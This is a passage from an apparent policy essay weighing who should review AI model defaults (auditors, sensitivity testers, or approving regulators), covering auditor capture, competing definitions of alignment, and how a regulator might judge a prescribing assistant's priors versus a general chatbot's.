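The danger depends on how much discretion a reviewer has. An auditor who counts how often a model gives B should get the same figure under any president. Whoever runs a sensitivity test has more room for bias in choosing the questions, although critics can propose others. An approving agency has the most room for bias because it can refuse approval. Company owners have political interests too, so leaving the decision to companies doesn't remove politics, but users can at least switch to a competitor with different defaults.

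Reviewers can also become too close to the companies they review. Under the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor, who may want to be rehired the next year. Publishing the report helps, but less if the developer redacts important findings.

The last objection is that nobody agrees on what a reviewer should look for. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings researchers give to "aligned": a system that reliably does what its developers and users want, one that does not worsen harmful trends in society, and one that does not pursue its own goals against human interests. Work toward one aim can set back another. For example, training a model to make fewer factual errors serves the first two aims but also makes the model more capable, which worries some of the researchers who care most about the third.

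Two competent reviewers could apply the same written principles to the same reference policy and disagree about whether to approve it. Razeghi cites a 2025 study in which Maarten Buyl and colleagues found that, in a large share of preference comparisons, the stated principles conflicted or favoured neither answer.

This objection barely weakens the case for auditing the record, because checking whether β was 0.5 requires no theory of alignment. It weakens the case for sensitivity tests only slightly more, because those tests show what changes and the reader decides whether the change is good. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's results also show that outsiders can measure a difference between models without agreeing on which one is right.

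Approving priors can require a regulator to make its own value judgments, which is a serious problem for a general chatbot but not for every product. Doctors largely agree on what counts as a dangerous dose, so a regulator could ask the maker of a prescribing assistant to justify its priors in advance, much as the FDA does with drug companies. The regulator would have no comparable measure of a wrong answer for a chatbot that advises people on whether to take a job abroad or stay near their parents. It could reject a reference policy that leaned toward leaving only by preferring one that leaned toward staying or by deciding what an even balance would be.
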